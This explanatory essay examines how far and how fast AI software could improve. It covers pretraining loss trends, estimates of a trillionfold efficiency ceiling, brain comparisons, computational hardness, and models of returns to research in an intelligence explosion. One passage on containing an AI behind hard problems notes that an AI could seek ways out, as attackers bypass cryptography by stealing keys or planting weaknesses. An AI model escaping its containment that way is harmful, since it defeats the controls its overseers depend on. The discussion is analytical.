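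Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many changes to model design made very large training runs possible, for instance by preventing training from breaking down. Patel and Han's small experiments could not measure that benefit. Careful selection of data may also help a large model less than a small one, because a large model has more capacity to absorb poor text.

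### The fall in loss since early 2026

These studies stop in 2023 or rely on small public models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's own *base models*, which have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques in AI merely make use of the intelligence that comes from pretraining. The models were tested on code that OpenAI had written itself and kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises the main figures. The middle column below converts each loss into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token.

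| Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, as a forecast |

In an analysis for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and one year at the second. METR later estimated that the decline had sped up by a factor of between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan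 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A scaling law predicts the opposite bend, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If the measurements are sound, OpenAI's effective compute must have grown much faster in 2026 than earlier. That growth could have come from better algorithms, larger training runs or both. As Raschka points out, OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model used, so it can't show how much each contributed.

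gw (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, explains the sudden drop in loss without assuming a lasting change in the pace of research. According to *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computing power that it had previously been unable to put into pretraining. If so, the drop was partly catching up, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace of progress. Loss fell by about 0.23 in roughly four years, or 0.06 a year, which is more than twice the rate before the break but well under half the rate after it.

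Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress before 2026. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that this matters little for models that anyone can download, because their losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

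Techkoll reports that METR found no matching speedup in two indexes of general ability, which combine scores from many tests. Such a speedup might be expected if pretraining had suddenly become much more productive. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on an answer. Progress in that skill can raise test scores without lowering the loss, and it may have been faster before 2026.

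Other evidence shows that loss leaves out a large part of progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated the size of this effect from 19 downloadable reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best scores overall.

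In December Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to limit development. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable. Together the curves are good evidence that pretraining had not reached its limit by late 2026, but they don't show how much of the improvement would have happened on fixed hardware.

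### An estimate of twelve orders of magnitude

Past progress cannot show where improvement will stop, so some researchers estimate the limit directly. The best-known estimate, Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), concludes that better software could increase effective compute about a trillionfold, or 12 orders of magnitude. That is about 40 doublings, which would take about 27 years at the rate Ho and colleagues found, one doubling every eight months.

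| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | How Forethought arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning as efficiently as a person | 5 | 10²⁹ operations to train a future model, against 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning |
| Learning more efficiently than a person | 4 to 10 | Better data and better algorithms than the brain's |
| Total | 9 to 15 | The midpoint is 12 |

The first row amounts to a claim that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. But Forethought did not measure this for any model. It projected the 10²⁹ operations for GPT-6, which did not exist when the note appeared in March 2025, by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It also assumed that one operation in GPT-6 would be as useful as one in the brain, and acknowledged that the true value could be higher or lower.

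For the second row, Forethought points out that people spend little of their lives on focused study and that the data they learn from could be much better. Brains also evolved under biological constraints, through a blind process. The large differences in ability between people suggest that the human design has not reached a limit. These are reasonable grounds to expect some further room, but how much is a matter of judgement. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of a million, and no existing system demonstrates even the lower end.

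Multiplying the two rows together could also overstate the total, because improvements can overlap. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, separate improvements that should have multiplied to a factor of 21.7 gave only 7.9 when combined. Forethought's factors could overlap in the same way, though Forethought also left out gains other than training efficiency, which would raise the total. Forethought calls its note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

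### What the brain can show

The figure of 10²⁴ operations corresponds to a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because neurons don't perform arithmetic operations the way chips do. A common way to estimate it is to count signals. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, or connections between neurons. If each passes 1 to 100 signals a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

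The brain's true rate could be higher. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, notes that a lot of computation may happen inside the branches of each neuron. If the rate is ten times higher, the brain's apparent efficiency advantage is ten times smaller. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, human learning would take 10²⁶ operations, and the projected GPT-6 would be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain instead of 100,000 times.

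The answer also depends on which model one compares with the brain. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, only 20 times the figure for a human lifetime. The gap grew from 20 to 100,000 times because Forethought expected later models to use more compute, not because it expected their algorithms to be worse. The comparison measures efficiency only if the model and the person have learned the same amount. A language model can write in dozens of languages and recall facts from millions of documents, though it may still be worse than a child at other tasks. Some of the extra compute therefore goes toward knowledge that no person has.

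The difference in data is easier to measure. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. According to Patel and Han, the largest models train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, several hundred thousand times as many. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions. Even so, a present-day model seems unlikely to reach an adult's command of language from 220 million words, which suggests that much more data-efficient methods exist.

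A person doesn't start learning from nothing. The essay suggests that evolution may have done most of the training already, and that childhood only adjusts the result, much as developers can adapt an existing model to a new task with little extra computation. Many animals can walk and find food soon after birth with very little learning. If this is right, a fair comparison would add to the brain's total at least part of evolution's computation over hundreds of millions of years, and the brain's advantage might disappear.

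But the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses one by one. Evolution must therefore have supplied mostly general things, such as the brain's layout, its rules for learning and some instincts. In an AI system, these would count as the algorithm. Finding them might take an enormous amount of research, but developers would not then have to repeat evolution's search for every training run. So evolution's contribution is better evidence that such an algorithm would be hard to find than that none exists.

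The human brain shows that its level of learning efficiency is possible, but not that it is the maximum. A commenter on the essay calls people "an existence proof for more sample efficient algorithms" and argues that the brain is far from the limit, since neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. However, those are limits of the brain's hardware, so they are weak evidence of how much better its learning algorithm could be.

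The brain also gives a lower bound on achievable efficiency only for machines that can run its algorithm. A brain's synapses store information where it is used and can all work at once, while a chip has to move numbers between memory and processor. According to the essay, the brain's connections also run in loops, and it can't send signals backwards through its synapses, as the standard method for training neural networks would require. An algorithm that is efficient in the brain might need many more operations on existing chips. If it needed 100 times as many, two of Forethought's first five orders of magnitude would disappear.

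### Reasons to expect a nearer ceiling

**Irreducible error.** No model can always predict what someone will write next. Many words could follow "I really like", and the text so far doesn't determine which one the writer will choose. Even the most efficient algorithm can't reduce a model's loss below this uncertainty.

The loss approaches that floor slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the floor at 1.9 and found that the loss above it falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is the amount of compute. Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute. If the pattern continued, all of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude would reduce the loss above the floor by a factor of 13, so a model with a loss of 2.9 would improve to about 1.98.

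The drop in loss from a trillionfold gain is small, but small differences in loss can matter a great deal. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell by only 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that produced the company's first groundbreaking mathematics, though better reinforcement learning also contributed to that result. It is also uncertain where the floor lies. Ho and colleagues left it out of most versions of their formula because they could not estimate it well from their data. A limit on how well a model can predict what people will write also may not limit how well it can solve problems, since it can try several approaches and check the results.

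**Finite data.** The term B/D^β in the scaling formula depends only on the amount of data, D, so a company that has used all the available text can't reduce this part of the loss by building a larger model. The takeoff essay concludes that more compute and better algorithms would then only produce the current models faster, not better ones. Patel and Han similarly worry that if most progress in pretraining has come from better data, progress could stall, because people can improve a fixed collection of text only so far. *Synthetic data*, which AI systems generate, could get around this limit, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works.

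Better algorithms can also learn more from the same text. Ho and colleagues include this in their formula as "effective data", and human learning suggests that there is plenty of room for improvement. The essay argues that a model that had learned everything in existing text would still have to acquire new knowledge, and that experiments in the physical world take time. This is a serious limit in fields such as medicine, but it matters less where a computer can check the results. The essay accepts that chess and Go programs can improve by playing against themselves, because the rules determine the outcome. Proof checkers can likewise verify results in mathematics, and tests can do so for much of programming.

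**The limits of neural networks.** Software in general may have far more room to improve than the kind of system that companies now build. The essay notes that one common type of neural network dates from the 1980s, and says it would be surprising if people had missed a huge improvement for 40 years. The transformer is a strong counterexample. It appeared in 2017, after decades of work on neural networks, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it accounts for most of the measured progress.

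Their results also suggest why the next such step could be hard to find. Small refinements have added less than a factor of ten in total, so further large gains may need another new design. A new design may look no better than existing ones, or even worse, until someone tries it in a very large training run, and researchers can do only a few of these on fixed hardware. Automated searches such as AlphaEvolve have to score many candidates, which takes little compute when each is a short piece of code but a great deal when each is a new way to train a large model. Some of the possible improvements might therefore not be found for a long time.

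The takeoff essay also argues more generally that every exponential process eventually meets a limit, and that algorithms will too. Its example is sorting, where the largest gain came early, between bubble sort in 1956 and quicksort in 1959, and later methods such as Timsort in 2002 were only slightly better.

Progress in sorting algorithms leveled off because the early methods had nearly reached the lower bound for sorting by comparisons. Nobody has found a similar bound for learning a language. In reply to comments, the author called the argument about algorithms the weakest in the essay and agreed that the brain's low power consumption points to "huge efficiency gains" somewhere. One commenter agreed that growth would eventually flatten, but expected this to happen far above human ability.

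Some limit exists, since a program has to read its training data at least once. Training a model with a trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while reading the tokens takes only about 10¹³ steps, almost 13 orders of magnitude fewer. This bound therefore leaves enough room for Forethought's estimate, although there may be no algorithm that comes anywhere near the bound.

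## Whether hard problems put a cap on intelligence

Better algorithms could make AI systems much cheaper to train without making them much more capable. Many tasks get harder so quickly as they grow that even a huge increase in computing power or software efficiency improves the results only a little. If designing better AI is one of these tasks, machine intelligence could level off long before researchers run out of shortcuts.

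### Linear progress in chess

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten made this argument on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially for more than 30 years, but the skill of chess programs, measured by Elo rating, had risen almost linearly.

The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. The rate at which intelligence, I, improves would then be proportional only to its logarithm:

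dI/dt = k log I

Here k is a constant. Intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, where T is time. Between T = 1,000 and T = 1 million, it would increase 2,000-fold, only twice as much as under linear growth. Growth would be exponential only if the rate of improvement were proportional to I.

This result depends on how skill is measured. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that some readers replied that linear gains in Elo rating are exponential gains in quality. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. At 50 points a year, 30 years of progress give the newer program odds of more than 5,000 to 1 against the older one. Progress in chess is thus linear in points and exponential in odds, but neither scale measures how much faster a stronger AI could design its successor.

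Felten accepts that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but he finds it "very plausible" that it is, and thinks people who believe in an intelligence explosion have to show why it isn't. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also considers their assumptions about growth poorly supported.

### How hard it is to build a better mind

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam had made a similar case in early 2014 in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, using chemistry as his starting point. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when chemists began to simulate molecules, but accurate simulation is still hard because the work grows steeply with the molecule's size. With a trillion times more computing power, a method that takes N² steps for a molecule of size N can handle a molecule a million times larger, but a method that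 takes N⁷ steps, as some of the most accurate ones do, can handle one only about 50 times larger.

Naam thought designing a mind was probably a problem of this kind. A reader, Paul Baumbart, plotted what would happen if each AI designed the next, and Naam published the graph in a second post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. In the graph, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a designer with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2.

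A calculation from these definitions shows why most such curves flatten. Suppose the difficulty of building a mind of intelligence x is x². The first designers built an AI of intelligence 2, so they can manage a difficulty of 4. Their AI can do twice as much work as they can in the same time, so it can manage a difficulty of 8 and build a mind of intelligence √8, or 2.83. The next mind has an intelligence of 3.36, and the series never passes 4.

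| Difficulty of building intelligence x | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 4 | 8 | None |
| x^1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2,048 |
| x^1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 8 |
| x² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 |
| x³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 |

Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly prevents a runaway. But the limit depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured. If difficulty grows as x^1.1, the series levels off at 2,048 times the intelligence of the first designers, and a limit that high would matter very little. Gwern Branwen similarly objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that growth can stop and still change the world, provided it stops well above the human level.

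The limits in the table also come from assuming that every AI gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch. If each AI continues its predecessor's work, the limits disappear. Intelligence then grows linearly with time when the difficulty is x², and as the square root of time when it is x³. Steeply rising difficulty is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion, but it doesn't imply a cap.

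In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) disagreed with Naam but thought nobody knew enough to be sure. Hertling compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities.

### Hardness instead of intelligence

Adams would remove the word "intelligence" from such arguments. Computer science has no definition of it that anyone can use to prove theorems or calculate limits, so it isn't clear what the vertical axis of a graph like Baumbart's measures. Hardness does have an exact meaning, which covers NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman problem or choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Adams suggests that engineers who want to contain an AI could surround it with obstacles made from hard problems, much as cryptographers use hard problems to protect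 messages.

Adams is right that hardness is the better-defined idea, but it describes problems, and people who ask about the limits of AI usually want to compare solvers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, notes that P versus NP "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". Humans and machines would face the same limit, and a machine would only need better imperfect methods to outperform people.

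Around 2011 a commenter on *What To Do*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that P ≠ NP made enormous gains in software less likely. Many scenarios for a sudden rise in machine intelligence assumed such gains. The commenter argued that an AI that redesigned itself would keep running into NP-complete problems. One example is assigning values to a processor's few fast storage slots so that values needed at the same time get different slots, which amounts to colouring a network so that linked points have different colours. For some simpler tasks, such as finding greatest common divisors, the known algorithms are already close to the best possible.

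Others in these discussions accepted that physics allows much better hardware, but argued that strong versions of ETH would limit software far more than physics limits hardware. They concluded that an AI that could improve only its software would soon see its progress slow.

The refutation of ETH in October 2026 removed that premise, but it made the tasks hardly any easier, because the new algorithms are no faster on inputs small enough for a computer to store. A program that assigns storage slots still relies on the same heuristics. The argument was therefore weak even while most experts believed ETH. ETH described how worst-case running times grow as inputs become arbitrarily large, whereas self-improving software handles inputs of particular sizes, and most of those inputs come from code that somebody wrote for a purpose.

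One reply in these discussions, which didn't rely on complexity theory, was that people had many skills machines lacked, and machines could acquire them without improving on any algorithm already near its limit. Later events supported this, as programs learned to translate, recognise faces and write software without needing a faster way to find greatest common divisors. However, the room for this kind of improvement shrinks as machines catch up with people, and the argument doesn't establish how far machines could surpass human ability.

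### The premises of the argument

Branwen reconstructs the general argument as a chain of premises and considers each of the main ones questionable or false:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are computationally hard.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
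5. Slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run.

Premise 1 relies on proofs about the worst case, and typical cases can be far easier. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to find settings that make a neural network fit its training data exactly, even if the network has only three nodes. Companies can now train networks with billions of settings because they need only a good fit and their data have plenty of regularities.

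Protein folding is similar. Naam pointed out that some versions of the problem are exponentially difficult. But proteins in living cells usually fold quickly, so they are not the worst cases. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many of them accurately.

Approximate answers are another way around hardness, but the commenter on *What To Do* replied that for some problems a nearly optimal answer is as hard to find as an optimal one. The Unique Games theorem has since confirmed this for many problems. These results also concern the worst case, though, and a program may do much better on the networks people actually have.

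Sometimes an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. A self-driving car can measure distances with lasers instead of judging them by eye as a driver does.

Against premise 3, Branwen argues that better code and special hardware can make one agent thousands of times faster than another. How much this helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. A thousandfold speedup lets an n³ algorithm handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but lets a 2ⁿ algorithm handle only about ten more items. So this argument about constant factors is strong for problems with fast algorithms or good heuristics, but weak for problems that require exponential time. Branwen also notes that a powerful AI could acquire more computers, which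 is a fair objection to Naam but doesn't address what software can achieve on fixed hardware.

Premises 4 and 5 are about consequences. If a shipping company spends half its revenue on transport and keeps 4% as profit, using better planning to cut transport costs by 2% raises its profit by a quarter. Small advantages also accumulate. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games, and about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

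Animal brains show the same contrast between small gains and large effects. By Branwen's figures, a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron seems to have added less than the one before, but people have remade much of the planet.

These examples show that slightly better problem-solving can have large effects. They don't refute Felten's prediction, which was about how fast intelligence would grow. An AI could improve slowly and still eventually win nearly every contest with people, as chess programs did after decades of steady gains.

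### Route planning and satisfiability

Both sides of the argument can be tested on the travelling salesman problem. Branwen notes that researchers have found the shortest tour for an example with 85,900 cities, a size at which the problem looks hopeless on paper. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, and even the best general guarantee, roughly 2ⁿ steps, gives a number with almost 26,000 digits.

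A program can find the shortest tour, and prove that it is the shortest, by narrowing down its length from above and below. One part of the program takes a reasonable tour and improves it through small changes, such as replacing two links that cross. Another part solves an easier version of the problem, which also allows solutions that aren't proper tours, such as two separate loops. The best solution to this easier version can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. The program then adds conditions that exclude the improper solutions, which raises the bound. Once the bound equals the length of the best tour found so far, the program has proved that no shorter tour exists.

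When the best tour found is longer than the proven lower bound, the gap between them is the most that the tour could still be shortened. By 2007 researchers had a tour through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, which is less than five kilometres on a route of 10,000 kilometres. Although the problem is NP-complete, existing methods come so close to the shortest tour that a far more intelligent planner could hardly improve on them. It would have to find gains elsewhere, for example by working out where to put the depots.

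Satisfiability shows the same contrast, and also its limits. In results from 2012 that Branwen quotes, Rintanen translated planning tasks into satisfiability problems. One had 19.89 million variables and about 70 million conditions. The number of ways to set those variables has about six million digits, yet the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

Programs of this kind can fail on a much smaller problem. Suppose 21 pigeons have to go into 20 holes, with no two in the same hole. This is impossible, because there are more pigeons than holes. Written as a satisfiability problem, it has only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. But programs based on CDCL in effect construct proofs by a method called resolution, and in 1985 Armin Haken proved that for problems of this form, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number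 of holes. The difficulty comes from the method, since a program that can count solves the problem easily.

Other small problems seem to be hard for every method. If someone picks the conditions of a 3-SAT problem at random, with a little over four per variable, the best programs can fail at several hundred variables, and nobody knows of a pattern that would help. An opponent who wants to stop an AI can choose problems like these, but a delivery company or a software developer rarely meets them by accident.

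### Where the cap holds

Greater intelligence brings steeply diminishing returns in long-range prediction of chaotic systems, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about 1,000-fold. The forecast is then useful for 20 days. To extend it to 40 days, forecasters need starting measurements that are 1,000 times more precise, and 60 days requires another factor of 1,000. A better algorithm cannot make up for missing measurements. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala expects similar limits on predicting the behaviour of human societies.

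Sotala adds that even if prediction has a limit, people may not be close to it. The limit also matters less to an agent that can act. A ship's pilot doesn't have to predict every wave, because the pilot can correct the course as the ship drifts.

A lack of feedback can also limit an intelligent agent. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists performed badly. Forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right. An AI learning a job with slow or unclear feedback would face the same obstacle, however much computing power it had.

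Good ciphers are a better example of a computational cap, because their designers block the usual ways around hardness. Users pick keys at random, so there are no easy typical cases. A nearly correct key is useless, which rules out approximation. Constant-factor gains hardly matter when an attack would take trillions of years. Small advantages don't add up either, since an attacker who has searched a millionth of the keys has almost certainly learned nothing about the message.

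But no one has proved that ciphers are hard to break, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show it. Adams wrote that serious people mostly don't worry about strong AI defeating cryptography. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have since found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Attackers can also obtain protected information without solving the mathematical problem that protects it. Branwen lists ways the NSA has done this, including intercepting computers in the post to install hardware bugs, stealing keys and planting weaknesses in software. Adams proposes surrounding an AI with hard problems, but the AI could look for similar ways out.

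Designing better AI is more like planning a route than breaking a cipher. A slightly better training method produces a slightly better model, researchers can often combine it with other improvements, and nobody needs the best possible method. In route planning, worst-case hardness has not prevented excellent results. Unlike a route planner, though, an AI researcher may have to train a large model to find out how good a new method is.

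## From room for improvement to growth in intelligence

Software could have enormous room to improve and still improve slowly. The ceiling limits how far progress can go on given hardware, while r, the returns to software research, determines whether progress speeds up on the way. People often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other. If many shortcuts remain, the ceiling is far away, but r can still be below 1 if each shortcut takes much more work to find than the one before.

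### A model of the feedback loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, with A = 1 after one unit of research. If each doubling of total research doubles efficiency r times, then reaching efficiency A takes A^(1/r) units of research altogether. With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last. With r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much. A team that supplies research effort E therefore makes efficiency grow at a rate proportional to

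E × A^(−1/r).

If a fixed number of people do the research, E is constant and the growth rate falls as A rises, whatever the value of r. AI researchers change this. Doubling their efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many of them, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

A × A^(−1/r) = A^(1 − 1/r).

The exponent is positive only if r is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.89 times as long for r = 1.2 and 1.35 times as long for r = 0.7. This is the basic model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes 30 days.

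| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 40 days | 30 days | 27 days | 19 days |
| 5th | 98 days | 30 days | 19 days | 5 days |
| 10th | 435 days | 30 days | 11 days | 11 hours |

With r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but the first five doublings still take only about ten months and make the software 32 times more efficient. With r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 275 days. That can't happen, so something outside the formula has to stop the process.

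### What a ceiling changes

The simplest addition to the model is a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. The next table applies this rule to the same model, again with a first doubling that takes 30 days.

| r at the start | Distance to the ceiling | Doublings in the first year | Total gain in the first year | Fastest doubling |
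|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 doublings | 5 | About 30 times | 30 days |
| 0.7 | 40 doublings | 5 | About 30 times | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 20 doublings | 11 | About 2,000 times | 23 days |
| 1.2 | 40 doublings | 15 | About 33,000 times | 19 days |

Forty doublings is roughly a trillionfold improvement, which is how much room Forethought has estimated is left in AI software. If r starts at 0.7, raising the ceiling from a millionfold to a trillionfold improvement makes almost no difference in the first year. The higher ceiling matters more if r starts at 1.2, because r then stays above 1 for longer.

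In the last row, r drops below 1 after seven doublings. The eighth doubling is the fastest, the 20th takes about four months and the 25th takes five years. Progress therefore almost stops when the software is about a million times more efficient than at the start, although the ceiling is still a factor of a million away. This result depends heavily on the assumption that r falls in equal steps, which has little evidence behind it. If r stayed at 1.2, the software would reach the ceiling in nine months.

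Davidson and Houlden's full model also allows for AI researchers duplicating one another's work and sharing a fixed amount of computing power. In their median case, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. Progress still accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but the pace changes more gradually. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 89%, and with r = 0.7 it takes 109% as long instead of 135%.

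### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort every twelve, r is 1.5. Forethought collects results for several fields. Most of these results come from Epoch AI, which usually measures effort by the number of researchers.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Satisfiability programs | 3.5 |
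| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |

Satisfiability programs have the highest estimated r even though Grace found that they improved more slowly than software in most other fields. A field can progress slowly and still have a high r if the effort going into it grows even more slowly.

Forethought also applies the calculation to the textbook algorithms that Sherry and Thompson surveyed. On very large inputs, the median algorithm family improved by 28% a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. But few programmers work on new algorithms, and Forethought advises particular caution with this figure.

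None of these numbers directly measures what would happen if AI systems did all the research on fixed hardware. Forethought's best guess for recent AI software is between 1 and 4, and it lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
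| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer collect the easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its ceiling | 1.2 |

Most of the adjustments are judgements, and several change r by more than the difference between the result and 1. Without the doubling for more capable models, for example, r would be about 0.85 even before the last step. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, so their statement that progress will probably accelerate at first follows from the range they chose.

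### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he points out that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. An explosion would require growth to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, and Thorstad thinks proponents have not given strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim.

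The main reply is that the model already includes diminishing returns. Even with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. An argument against an explosion has to show that the work more than doubles each time.

Ideas for better computer chips did get harder to find, but it took only about four doublings of research effort, an 18-fold rise, to keep chips improving between the early 1970s and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 19 times over the same period, so r was between 4 and 5. Forethought cites similar or higher estimates of r based on the price of computing, but suspects they are somewhat too high.

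The same calculation for the United States economy supports Thorstad's view. Research effort there had to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady. Output per person, growing at about 2% a year, takes about 35 years to double, so r was only about 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r differed by a factor of more than ten, so we can't infer from diminishing returns in general whether r for software is above or below 1.

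Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger. Most estimates of r for software have ranges that include 1, and they come from a period when hardware was growing quickly. Davidson and Houlden also note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, so returns in software may diminish more steeply as the field matures.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden combine the range for r with estimates of the distance to the ceiling and the jump in speed when AI takes over the research. They imagine a system that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to progress only 2 to 32 times faster than in the early 2020s, with a median of 8. Their evidence includes a survey of five AI researchers and a simple economic formula.

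In about 60% of their simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happens within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth does. They count a year of progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute, so three years is a thousandfold increase. Their scenario has no pauses for safety checks or legal review.

The 60% does not depend mainly on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power, so eight times the usual software progress on fixed hardware is four times the usual overall progress. A median start would pass the three-year mark even if r were exactly 1 and progress never accelerated. Acceleration matters more for the ten-year mark, which also requires a distant ceiling.

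The initial jump may be smaller in practice, because less capable systems will already have made some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which AI takes over the work gradually, and their main conclusions stayed the same. They still describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI research also requires experiments, and the computing power for them doesn't grow if the hardware is fixed. If testing an idea occupies a tenth of a company's machines for a week, the company can test ten ideas a week whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. More researchers may still help if they choose their experiments more carefully or learn the same things from smaller ones.

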